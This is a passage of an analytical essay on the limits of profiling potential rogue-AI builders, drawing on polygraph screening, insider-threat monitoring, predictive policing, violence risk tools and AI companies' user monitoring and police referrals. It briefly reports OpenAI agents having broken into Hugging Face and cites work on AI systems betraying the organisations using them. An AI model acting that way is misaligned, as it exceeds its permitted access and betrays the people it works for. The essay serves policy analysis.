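Polygraph examiners dispute how inaccurate the test is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), the American Polygraph Association cites 80 projects that found accuracy between 80 and 98 percent. Most of these concerned specific events, such as a crime, and the association concedes that there is little research on screening. But even if a screening test were right about 98 percent of spies and 98 percent of innocent employees, in a workforce of 10,000 with ten spies it would flag about 200 innocent people along with the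 spies. At a base rate of 1 in 33,000, about 1 in 670 people flagged would be a spy.

The result of a polygraph test also depends on who reads the charts. The National Research Council describes a 1981 experiment in which six experienced interpreters judged the charts of 15 people who were guilty of a mock crime and 15 who were innocent, rating their confidence on an eight-point scale. With the same cut-off for all six, the most cautious interpreter would have wrongly accused 27 percent of the innocent people and the least cautious 76 percent.

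### What agencies did with the results

Most agencies avoided mass false alarms by flagging very few people. The Department of Defense reported in 2001 that 290 of 8,784 people given counterintelligence polygraphs, or 3 percent, showed significant reactions or provided substantive information. If the polygraph scores of spies and innocent people follow bell curves of equal width and the accuracy index is 0.80, a threshold that flags 3 percent of innocent people would catch only about a quarter of spies.

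The National Research Council thought that Hanssen would probably have passed if he had taken three such tests during 15 years of spying, even without trying to beat them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed two, in 1986 and 1991. His colleagues could take those results as evidence of his innocence. Officials in several agencies told the council's committee that passing a polygraph cleared a person of suspicion, but a pass is very weak evidence of innocence when so few people fail.

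A commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, found that the CIA had at one point accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left the officers concerned effectively suspended, sometimes for years. The commission still wanted the FBI to use polygraphs more, for the staff who could do the most damage. Limiting the tests to those staff reduces the number of false alarms, but as the National Research Council pointed out, it doesn't make any particular flag more likely to be right.

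The best defence of the polygraph is that it may deter spies and prompt confessions. Some spies may never apply for a job that requires a test, and some employees confess during the interview because they believe the machine will catch them. A confession is much stronger evidence than a polygraph chart. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), which announced the study, accepted that the tests may have both effects and suggested that much of their usefulness comes from their mystique. The committee found hardly any research on how strong the deterrent effect is, but if it depends on people believing in the machine, it is probably weakest among those who have read the research.

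The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, had commissioned the study. It had begun screening employees with polygraphs only in 1999, after evidence emerged that China might have stolen weapons secrets, and Congress then pushed it to test far more people. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress criticised the department's first response to the study. In October 2006 the department issued a rule under which, apart from random tests, it stopped screening employees by polygraph unless there was a specific cause. An employee would take the test if, for example, a counterintelligence review suggested unreported contact with a foreign power, or if another agency required it for an assignment. The department also barred managers from denying anyone access because of a polygraph result alone.

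The number of employees subject to testing fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. At the roughly 16 percent false alarm rate in the council's first example, testing 20,000 people would flag about 3,200 innocent employees, while testing 2,500 would flag about 400. Testing for cause also raises the base rate among those tested, as tips do, but random testing does not.

### Software that watches computers

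A polygraph takes a few hours every few years, but an employer can record what people do on their computers all day. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded PRODIGAL, a research system that tried to pick out malicious employees from such records. In a 2013 paper, Ted Senator and colleagues described tests on real data from a large company, where monitoring software logged about 5.5 million actions a day by some 5,500 people. A separate team added invented cases of employees who stole information or sabotaged systems, without telling the developers where these cases were.

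PRODIGAL used more than 100 measures to compare each person's day with their own past behaviour and with that of their colleagues. Some of its algorithms looked for particular kinds of wrongdoing and others for anything unusual. Its best accuracy index over two months was 0.979, far above the 0.90 that was judged too optimistic in the polygraph study. Among the 50 most suspicious days, malicious ones were up to 65 times as common as in a random selection.

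Fifty cases in two months is about one per working day, which a single analyst could check. Used this way, the system does what defenders of data mining said such systems should do, which is help an analyst decide where to look first. Catching most insiders would be harder. If the scores for malicious and harmless days follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80 percent of malicious days would also flag about 2 percent of harmless ones, or about 115 employees every working day.

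The figures of 0.979 and 65 were also the best results from many algorithms, and a company can't know beforehand which algorithm will do best. Henry Goldberg and colleagues addressed this in a later paper covering 16 months of data. They combined the algorithms without specifying what to look for, and the combination came within 5 percent of the best single algorithm identified afterwards.

A larger doubt about PRODIGAL is that its test cases, though realistic, were invented, and real insiders may behave differently. Even if the system raised the odds 65-fold, as it did in the trial, and one working day in a million belonged to a real spy, a day at the top of its list would have only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being a spy's.

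### Continuous vetting and Jack Teixeira

The US government used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances about every five years. It has been replacing these reviews with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records, and alert officials when something changes. Officials can then learn of an arrest within days instead of years. By October 2021 the Department of Defense had enrolled its entire cleared workforce.

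Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, got a top secret clearance in 2021, at age 19. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat service Discord, mainly to impress them. Posting secrets to friends doesn't show up in a credit report or criminal record, so continuous vetting had little chance of catching him.

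His colleagues had noticed, though. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and the next month his superiors told him to stop looking into material he didn't need. Early in 2023 someone saw him looking at such material again. The Air Force's inspector general later found that several people in his unit had known of worrying incidents and had deliberately failed to report them in full to security officials. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

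Logs of Teixeira's computer use, which investigators used after his arrest, also showed searches unrelated to his job, including for mass shootings. Software like PRODIGAL might have flagged him, but a supervisor might also have reported him with one phone call, and would have known that he had already ignored a warning. As with Axel Rudakubana, people close to him saw the danger, and the failure was in how it was handled afterwards.

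His case also shows that a warning sign can suggest a different threat from the one that follows. His school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about guns and Molotov cocktails, and he still got his clearance. Although the incident looks in hindsight like an obvious reason to refuse him, it suggested a risk of violence at school rather than of leaking documents, which is what he went on to do.

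### Scientists with access to pathogens

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone in sending them. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a National Research Council review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, so the case against him is strong in parts but unproven.

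If the FBI was right, Ivins was a trusted expert who released the pathogen he had been hired to defend against, which makes him the closest known parallel to a rogue insider at an AI company. He had many of the traits a profile might include. He had been obsessed with a student sorority for decades, and in 2000 he told a counsellor that he had planned to poison a young woman. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts who had read his medical records concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a clearance if the Army had known it.

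The panel members knew whose file they were reading, which may have influenced their judgement. The FBI had to look for the killer without that knowledge, and it spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest" in 2002. The government later cleared him and paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

US law already required an FBI check on everyone who handled the most dangerous pathogens, and it barred felons, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and people whom a court had committed to a mental institution. Ivins kept his access until late 2007. After his death, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether scientists should go through reliability programmes like those for people who guard nuclear weapons.

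The board advised against a national programme of that kind in 2009. It found little evidence that personality tests could predict which scientists would misuse a pathogen, and worried that heavy screening would drive good people out of the field. It preferred to rely on attentive managers and on colleagues who felt able to report a concern.

The numbers support the board's view. More than 10,000 people had access to these pathogens. A personality test with 80 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them and still have a 1 in 5 chance of missing someone like Ivins. Dismissing everyone it flagged would remove about a tenth of the people who develop vaccines and treatments.

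The government took only part of the advice. Since 2013, laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens have had to judge whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards. The rules left much of the method to each laboratory. There is no public evidence on whether these assessments have prevented an attack, and there may never be such evidence because attackers are so rare.

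### AI laboratories

Staff at an AI company can get access to a powerful model whose weights are not public, which most people deliberately trying to build a rogue AI lack. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, apply lessons from personnel security to AI, though they focus mainly on AI systems that betray the organisations using them. They acknowledge that many personnel-security practices have only limited evidence behind them, and that practitioners are "still struggling" to find valid and reliable signs that a person is becoming a risk.

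Most known insiders turned against their employer after joining it, and deliberate infiltrators are less common. A check at hiring would therefore miss most of the people it is meant to catch, however good its indicators. This pattern is based on insiders who were discovered, and careful infiltrators may be discovered less often. Still, Teixeira's behaviour at work revealed more than his application did, and an AI company would probably learn more from how its engineers use their access than from the opinions they give at an interview.

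AI systems may be easier to vet than the people who build them. Martin and Mercer point out that a language model can go through many automated tests quickly and might be fully evaluated in a day. Employees would not tolerate being tested with a thousand staged chances to steal. A company that tests a model can also measure how often it misbehaves, and nobody has measured that rate for potential spies.

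AI companies publish little about how they vet employees. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that several technology companies, including Google and OpenAI, had stepped up screening of staff and recruits because of fears of Chinese espionage. In July 2025 it reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see sensitive projects and installed fingerprint scanners, which are access controls rather than profiling. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to its model Claude Opus 4 to exclude theft by employees who already had access to systems that handled the weights, the insiders who could do most harm. No leading AI company appears to have published how many employees it flags or how many of those flags are correct.

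The best-documented theft by an AI company's employee shows how monitoring can fail. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand files about its AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. According to prosecutors, he copied the contents into a notes application on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google discovered these uploads only after he uploaded more files in December 2023 and the company learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He wanted to build a business, so a search for people with extreme views about AI would have missed him.

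### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even when a company knows exactly what an employee did, it may be unclear whether that employee was an insider threat. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

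Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, so the contact itself was authorised. The dispute must be about what he shared or how he shared it, and neither side has published those details.

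Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting work, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it but they never did. Martin and Mercer write that employees commonly keep old access rights when they change roles, which cyber security specialists call privilege creep. A program that looked for staff with access to mailboxes outside their current job would flag Wang whether or not she had done anything wrong.

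Balesni worked with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor advanced models. ABC News reports that, according to a letter the three published on October 8, he was careful to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, they also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

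There isn't enough public evidence to decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have found serious violations that it can't describe without revealing more secrets, and people who have lost their jobs have reasons to present their conduct favourably. But the company has an interest in how outsiders see its safety work. Neither side has said whether monitoring software, a colleague's report or something else started the investigation, so the case isn't evidence for or against any method of detection.

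The meaning of an indicator depends heavily on the employee's duties. Sending internal material to an outside organisation would be a reasonable indicator in any profile of people who might steal a model. It would be rare for an ordinary engineer, but someone assigned to help an outside investigator does it every week. Safety staff also study dangerous model behaviour, ask for unusual access and criticise their employer's plans, so a profile that ignored their roles would rank many of them among the most suspicious employees. A company could correct for this by comparing them only with each other, as PRODIGAL did with groups of colleagues, but a safety team may have too few members to show what is normal.

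The three researchers wrote that the dismissals were making the remaining staff "afraid to speak" up. If so, OpenAI may also receive fewer reports of real insider threats, because an engineer who sees a colleague copying weights has to be willing to talk to security staff and trust the company to treat the report fairly.

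## How well has predictive policing of individuals worked?

Chicago had 405 homicides in the year to March 2014, almost twice the number of known American spies since 1947. Violence is much more common than espionage or terrorism, so people trying to predict it have a higher base rate and far more past cases to learn from. If police can't pick out dangerous individuals in a violent city, they are unlikely to do better with people who might build rogue AI.

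Predictive policing uses software to predict crimes from past records. Some programs predict which small areas are likely to have a crime during the next shift, and others predict which people are likely to commit or suffer violence. Places are easier to predict because crime clusters. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a study in Seattle, where half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks. Errors about places also do less harm, because sending a patrol car to a quiet street doesn't put any particular person under suspicion.

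### Predicting places in Plainfield

In 2018 the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, subscribed to software from PredPol, a company later renamed Geolitica. About 80 times a day, the software predicted that a certain type of crime would occur in a box roughly 500 feet across during one police shift. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions matched a crime later reported. The hit rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries. The software correctly predicted only 34 of the 336 crimes of the types it covered.

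Plainfield suited this check because its officers ignored the software. When police act on a prediction and no crime follows, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime. The check's main weakness is that fewer than half of victims report crimes to the police, so the true hit rate could be two or three times as high as the measured rate.

The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems harsh for its predictions of robberies and assaults. If these crimes had been spread evenly across Plainfield's six square miles and around the clock, a randomly placed box would have been right about 0.05 percent of the time. The software was right about ten times as often. But an officer with a map of past crimes might have done as well, since anyone who knew the worst 4.5 percent of blocks in Seattle could have beaten chance by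 a factor of 11.

Field trials of software that predicts where crime will occur have had mixed results. In one trial, patrols guided by software reduced crime more than patrols guided by human analysts (Mohler et al., 2015), but developers of the software co-wrote the study. Another trial, which compared predicted blocks with ordinary crime mapping, found no reduction in property crime.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

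Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built Chicago's police a model to predict who would be involved in future shootings. It was based on the finding that people whose associates are murdered are at higher risk themselves. For each person with an arrest record, the first version used two counts from the previous five years: the number of people arrested with that person who later became homicide victims, and the number of victims who had been arrested with one of the person's fellow arrestees. Recent links counted for more, and each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the last. The model did not consider whether the person had ever been violent.

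In March 2013 the department sent its district commanders a Strategic Subject List of 426 people. It had planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone above a cut-off, but a central office changed the selection, based partly on its own intelligence. Some people with high scores therefore stayed off the list, which gave Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation RAND a comparison group. They drew it from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave the most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrests, risk score and other recorded traits. The method can't correct for anything missing from the records, such as the intelligence the central office used to choose between people.

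Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. The city's homicides fell by about four a month after the list came out, but the researchers found similar falls when they pretended it had come out several months earlier. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely as similar unlisted people to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate rests on only nine arrests, and arrest for a shooting was the only one of five outcomes that clearly differed between the two groups.

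The list may have failed to protect people because hardly anyone used it for that purpose. Commanders received no practical instructions, and most told their officers just to contact the people on it. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for possible suspects, even though it was a list of likely victims.

The list identified people at unusually high risk, but it missed nearly all of the city's homicide victims. Three of the 426 people on it were killed within a year, or 1 in 142, which was about 50 times the rate for the city as a whole. The other 402 of the year's 405 victims were not on the list. If the department had listed everyone with at least one link to an earlier victim, the list would have had about 18,000 names and included about 67 of the victims, or about 1 in 270 of the people listed.

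Later versions seem to have predicted gun violence much better. The developers reported in 2015 that 29 percent of the 400 highest scorers were involved in gun violence within 18 months. On the first list, 6.8 percent of people were victims of a shooting or arrested for one within a year. The longer follow-up period explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it. But neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five.

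By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The model now scored everyone arrested within a four-year period, however minor the offence, but left out shooting victims who had never been arrested. The department didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Any officer could look up the scores, and officers also wrote them into arrest reports, which people outside the department could read.

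Users often misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander estimated that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but only 16 percent were confirmed as members in the department's data. The model also counted arrests that had not led to a conviction. If police visited someone because of a score, that person could face harsher charges at a later arrest, even if a court had dismissed the charges that produced the score. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

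### Pasco County

Unlike Chicago's commanders, who received a list without instructions, deputies in Pasco County, Florida, were told clearly what to do. From 2011 the county's sheriff, Chris Nocco, built a programme to stop crime by identifying and pursuing "prolific offenders". *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), a Tampa Bay Times investigation, describes how it worked. Software gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. Appearing in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim, raised the score further. Analysts then reviewed the highest scorers and chose about 100. According to a court petition from the Southern Poverty Law Center, they chose from a pool of about 1,800 people, and those chosen stayed in the programme for at least two years.

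Deputies repeatedly visited the people on the list, often at night, and questioned their relatives and friends. If a family didn't cooperate, deputies looked for violations such as long grass or missing house numbers. They visited one 15-year-old, whose only charges were for stealing motorized bicycles with a friend, at least 21 times in about five months. In five years the programme targeted almost 1,000 people, at least a tenth of them under 18. *Pasco's sheriff uses grades and abuse histories to label schoolchildren potential criminals*, another article in the newspaper's series, reports that the sheriff's office also kept a separate list of children who might "fall into a life of crime".

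The sheriff's office credited the programme with a fall in burglaries, larcenies and car thefts. McGrory and Bedi found a similar fall in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and over the same period Pasco was the only one of the eight where violent crime rose. This comparison can't rule out a small benefit, but it gives little reason to believe in a large one. Most of the 21 targeted families the reporters interviewed found the visits unhelpful or unbearable, although two parents were glad of them.

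Residents sued, and the sheriff settled in December 2024, just before the trial. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the law firm that represented the residents, says the sheriff admitted that his deputies had violated the constitution in three ways: they had done more at people's homes than an ordinary visitor may do, interfered with family relationships, and restricted people's liberty without due process. He also promised never to restart the programme. The residents received $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. In an email that came out during the case, a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

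Pasco's records can't show how accurate the list was, because deputies were looking for reasons to arrest the people on it. Each arrest then added points to the person's score.

### How a prediction can confirm itself

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically what happens when police records guide searches and the searches add to those records. In a simple case, a city has two districts, A and B, and one officer. Each day a program sends the officer to one district, and it is more likely to choose the one with more recorded crimes. The officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11 percent chance on a visit to B.

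Every crime the officer finds is recorded, which makes the program more likely to send the officer back to the same district. B soon has slightly more recorded crimes than A, so the officer goes there more often and finds still more. Crimes in A go unrecorded on the days the officer is in B. In the long run the program sends the officer to B almost every day, although only 52 percent of the crime happens there.

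If the two districts had the same crime rate, the result would depend on the first records and on luck. If each district started with one recorded crime, the program would be as likely to send the officer to A 5 percent of the time in the long run as 50 percent.

Reports from residents weaken this loop, because people in both districts call the police no matter where the officer is. When these reports have half the weight in the records, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A 46 percent of the visits, which is close to its fair share. With a tenth of the weight, A gets 38 percent, and with a hundredth it gets 9 percent. The loop is therefore a serious problem mainly for offences that nobody reports, such as drug possession. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol's method to find drug crime. The program kept sending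 officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use.

The loop also depends on police acting on the predictions. The Markup found that in 11 police departments that used Geolitica, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days when the software predicted a crime there as on days when it didn't. Many officers may have ignored the software, as officers in Plainfield did.

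Predictions about people can produce evidence that seems to confirm them in the same way. People on Chicago's first list were 39 percent more likely than similar unlisted people to have a recorded interaction with the police in the following year. Later versions of the model counted arrests for violence and for illegal weapons. If officers searched someone because of a high score and found a gun, the arrest would raise the score and make the original prediction look right. Someone with a low score who carried a gun just as often might never be searched or arrested.

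### Violence risk tools

The largest body of evidence on predicting individual violence comes from prisons and psychiatric hospitals, where staff use structured checklists to help decide whom to release. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies of nine common tools, covering 24,847 people in 13 countries. Of these people, 5,879 went on to offend over an average of about four years.

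Of the people the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, a median of 41 percent committed a violent offence. To prevent one violent offence, an institution would have to detain about two people for the whole period, and usually at least one of them would not have committed one. The tools were better at identifying people who were safe to release, since 91 percent of those rated low risk did not offend violently.

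A precision of 41 percent is far higher than anything in terrorism screening, but most of it comes from the base rate. In the median study, 32 percent of the people assessed offended violently, so a flag raised the chance of violence only to about 41 percent. The tools flagged 92 percent of the people who became violent, but also 64 percent of those who did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. The table applies the same error rates to populations with different base rates.

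| Base rate of violent offending | Precision | People detained per offender stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 32 in 100 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.4% | 70 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14% | 700 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00014% | 700,000 |

Newer research gives little sign that the tools have improved. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals. For the four tools with enough good data on violence, the accuracy index ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. The median in the 2012 review was 0.72. The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, and only nine studies reported measures of error such as how many of the people flagged were harmless.

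Britain nevertheless uses such scores on a large scale. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, reports in *UK over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* that prison and probation staff in England and Wales assess more than 1,300 people a day with a system called OASys. It also reports that the government planned to replace OASys with a new digital tool in 2026.

The Ministry of Justice has also studied whether it can predict who will kill. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* describes the Homicide Prediction Project. The ministry ran the project with the Home Office and two police forces, using police and government data. According to Euronews' *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* (2025), the ministry called it a study of "offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide". The ministry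 later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". No accuracy figures appear to be public.

Even for murder, nearly all flags would likely be false alarms. England and Wales have 500 to 600 homicides a year among some 60 million people, or about 1 per 100,000. Suppose that people in the police data are ten times as likely to kill as the average person, and that the program has 80 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false alarm rate. About 1 in 1,250 of the people flagged would then kill someone in a given year. A probation officer might reasonably use such a flag to offer someone more support, but it couldn't justify locking anyone up. The European Union has banned some predictions of this kind.

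### Offering help along with warnings

The most successful programmes aimed at violent individuals have mostly chosen them by hand. In Boston in 1996, police and prosecutors, joined by social workers and clergy, began calling members of violent gangs to meetings. They warned that a killing by any member would bring a crackdown on the whole gang, and offered help to anyone who wanted to leave. Criminologists call this approach focused deterrence. An evaluation linked the Boston programme, Operation Ceasefire, to a 63 percent fall in youth homicides, although homicides were also falling in many other American cities.

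Saunders and colleagues cite a review of several such programmes that found them promising. They note that police and community groups, not algorithms, picked the participants, and that nearly all the studies measured crime across a whole area and did not track the people who were warned. The criminologist David Kennedy helped design the Boston programme, and Pasco's policies cited his research. He told McGrory and Bedi that Pasco's version combined "junk science and bad policing".

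The best evidence for using an algorithm comes from later work in Chicago. Sara Heller and colleagues trained a model on the police records of almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot. They chose to predict shooting victims instead of arrests because victims are much less likely to go unrecorded, which weakens the feedback loop. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13 percent were shot within 18 months, about 130 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. That precision is good enough for offering people jobs or counselling, because the help is still useful to someone who would not have been shot.

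READI Chicago, a randomised trial in the same city, tested such an offer. Monica Bhatt, Heller and colleagues studied 2,456 men at high risk of gun violence, some chosen by an algorithm and others referred by outreach workers or on leaving custody. About half were offered 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy. Over 20 months, the programme had no statistically significant effect on a combined measure of serious violence. But among the men referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent, and the men were victims 43 percent less often. These reductions were concentrated among the referred men with the highest predicted risk, so an algorithm may be most useful for ranking people already picked out by someone who knows them.

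### From shootings to rogue AI

Heller's model had a likelihood ratio of about 150 for its top 500 people. If a profile for people who deliberately build rogue AI were equally informative, and one person in a million were such a builder, about 1 flag in 6,700 would be correct. Even that is optimistic, because Heller's model was trained on thousands of shootings, and there are no confirmed builders to train on.

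Shootings also have victims, so hospitals and police learn of them even when nobody was monitoring the shooter. Someone preparing to release a rogue AI may harm nobody until the release, so the records would come mostly from monitoring. If an AI company reads the conversations of users who have asked about self-replication more closely than those of other users, it will find more rule-breaking among them even if they break the rules no more often. To check for this, the company could review a random sample of its other users just as closely.

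Focused deterrence would be hard to copy for people who want destruction, because it relied on Boston's gang members wanting to stay alive and out of prison. Bostrom thought no punishment would deter the people in his apocalyptic residual. A reckless developer is a more promising candidate. Someone who plans to release a self-sustaining agent as an art project might change the design after an engineer explains how it could go wrong. If the developer turns out to be harmless, the unnecessary conversation has taken only an afternoon.

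## What do threat reports about AI users and AI opponents show?

Attackers often tell friends or an online audience what they intend to do, and some now tell a chatbot. AI companies have records of everything users type, and they search these records for fraud, hacking, weapons research and signs of violence. The search for violent users is the closest existing equivalent to a search for people who might build rogue AI. It covers an enormous population, starts without an allegation against anyone, and can lead to police visiting a user's home.

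### From a conversation to a police referral

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), programs first scan what people write and do on ChatGPT. These programs include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as harmless or threatening, and hash-matching tools, which compare files with digital fingerprints of known illegal files. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass the case to colleagues who assess the danger using structured criteria. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

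OpenAI now applies that threshold more flexibly than it used to. The wording has changed little from an earlier version, quoted by Futurism, under which the company might refer a case that involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". But a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also uses automatic monitoring followed by human review. Constantin (2026) explains in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to give personal data to the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to reporting anyone. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that two recent referrals were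 made without a published threshold.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Neither company appears to have published how many conversations its programs flag for violence, how many of those flags reviewers reject, or how many referrals led police to someone planning an attack. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate the sensitivity, false alarm rate or precision of the companies' monitoring.

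The larger numbers that OpenAI publishes measure other things. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Programs can find much of that material by matching it to known images, but there is nothing comparable to match for an attack that hasn't happened. The page also lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, up from 10 in the previous six months, when OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. Because governments initiated these requests, the counts don't measure how well OpenAI itself identifies dangerous users.

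The closest thing to a published error rate comes from programs that block answers and don't report anyone. In 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. They made it refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. A version announced in 2026 refused about 0.05 percent, which is a very good result because a mistaken refusal is only a small annoyance. If the same program sent names to the police, a billion requests would produce 500,000 referrals at that rate.

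### A small share of a billion users

OpenAI has published a rate for a different kind of sensitive conversation. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. At the same rate, a billion users would mean 1.5 million people a week.

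These people need help, and most of them are no danger to anyone else. But the figure gives an idea of how much work it takes to review even a rare type of conversation. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 1.5 million users, the company would need about 3,600 full-time reviewers. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* says a small team examines possible threats to others.

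Suppose that conversations suggesting violence are a hundred times rarer. A billion users would then produce 15,000 flags a week, which about 36 reviewers could handle, or 195,000 a quarter. If the company referred 200 of those 195,000 to the police, that would be about 1 in 1,000. The real rate could be much higher or lower, but reviewers at a company of this size must dismiss nearly everything they see.

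Two hundred referrals a quarter can identify only a small share of future killers, however well the reviewers choose. If a billion users committed homicide at the rate of people in England and Wales, about 1 per 100,000 a year, about 2,500 of them would kill someone each quarter. Even if every referral concerned a different future killer, the referrals would cover only 8 percent of those 2,500 people. Many of the others would never have mentioned a killing to a chatbot, and many would not have planned one.

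### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT in June 2025.

The attacker had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort (2026) writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that OpenAI's automated system flagged the posts and about a dozen employees then reviewed them. Some of the employees wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm that has sued OpenAI over other deaths. OpenAI contacted the police about the account only after the shooting.

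Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025, so the case had not met the threshold for referral to the police. Some months before the letter, OpenAI had relaxed its criteria and brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same user account to the police under the new rules.

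OpenAI's decision in 2025 was a miss, but its program had worked, and its reviewers had taken the posts seriously enough to argue about them. The failure came at the assessment stage, as it did with Axel Rudakubana in Southport.

Whether that decision was unreasonable depends on how many other accounts looked the same. If OpenAI banned ten users that year for similar posts, it could easily have referred them all, but if it banned 10,000, the police would have received 10,000 names, mostly of people who write violent fiction, vent or try to shock. OpenAI hasn't published the number. O'Leary said the company would refer the account today, but didn't say how many harmless people it would also refer to the police under the new rules.

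A referral might not have stopped the shooting either. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said afterwards that officers had been to the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. If the officers had known about the posts, they might have acted differently, or they might have closed the case, as the FBI did with Tamerlan Tsarnaev.

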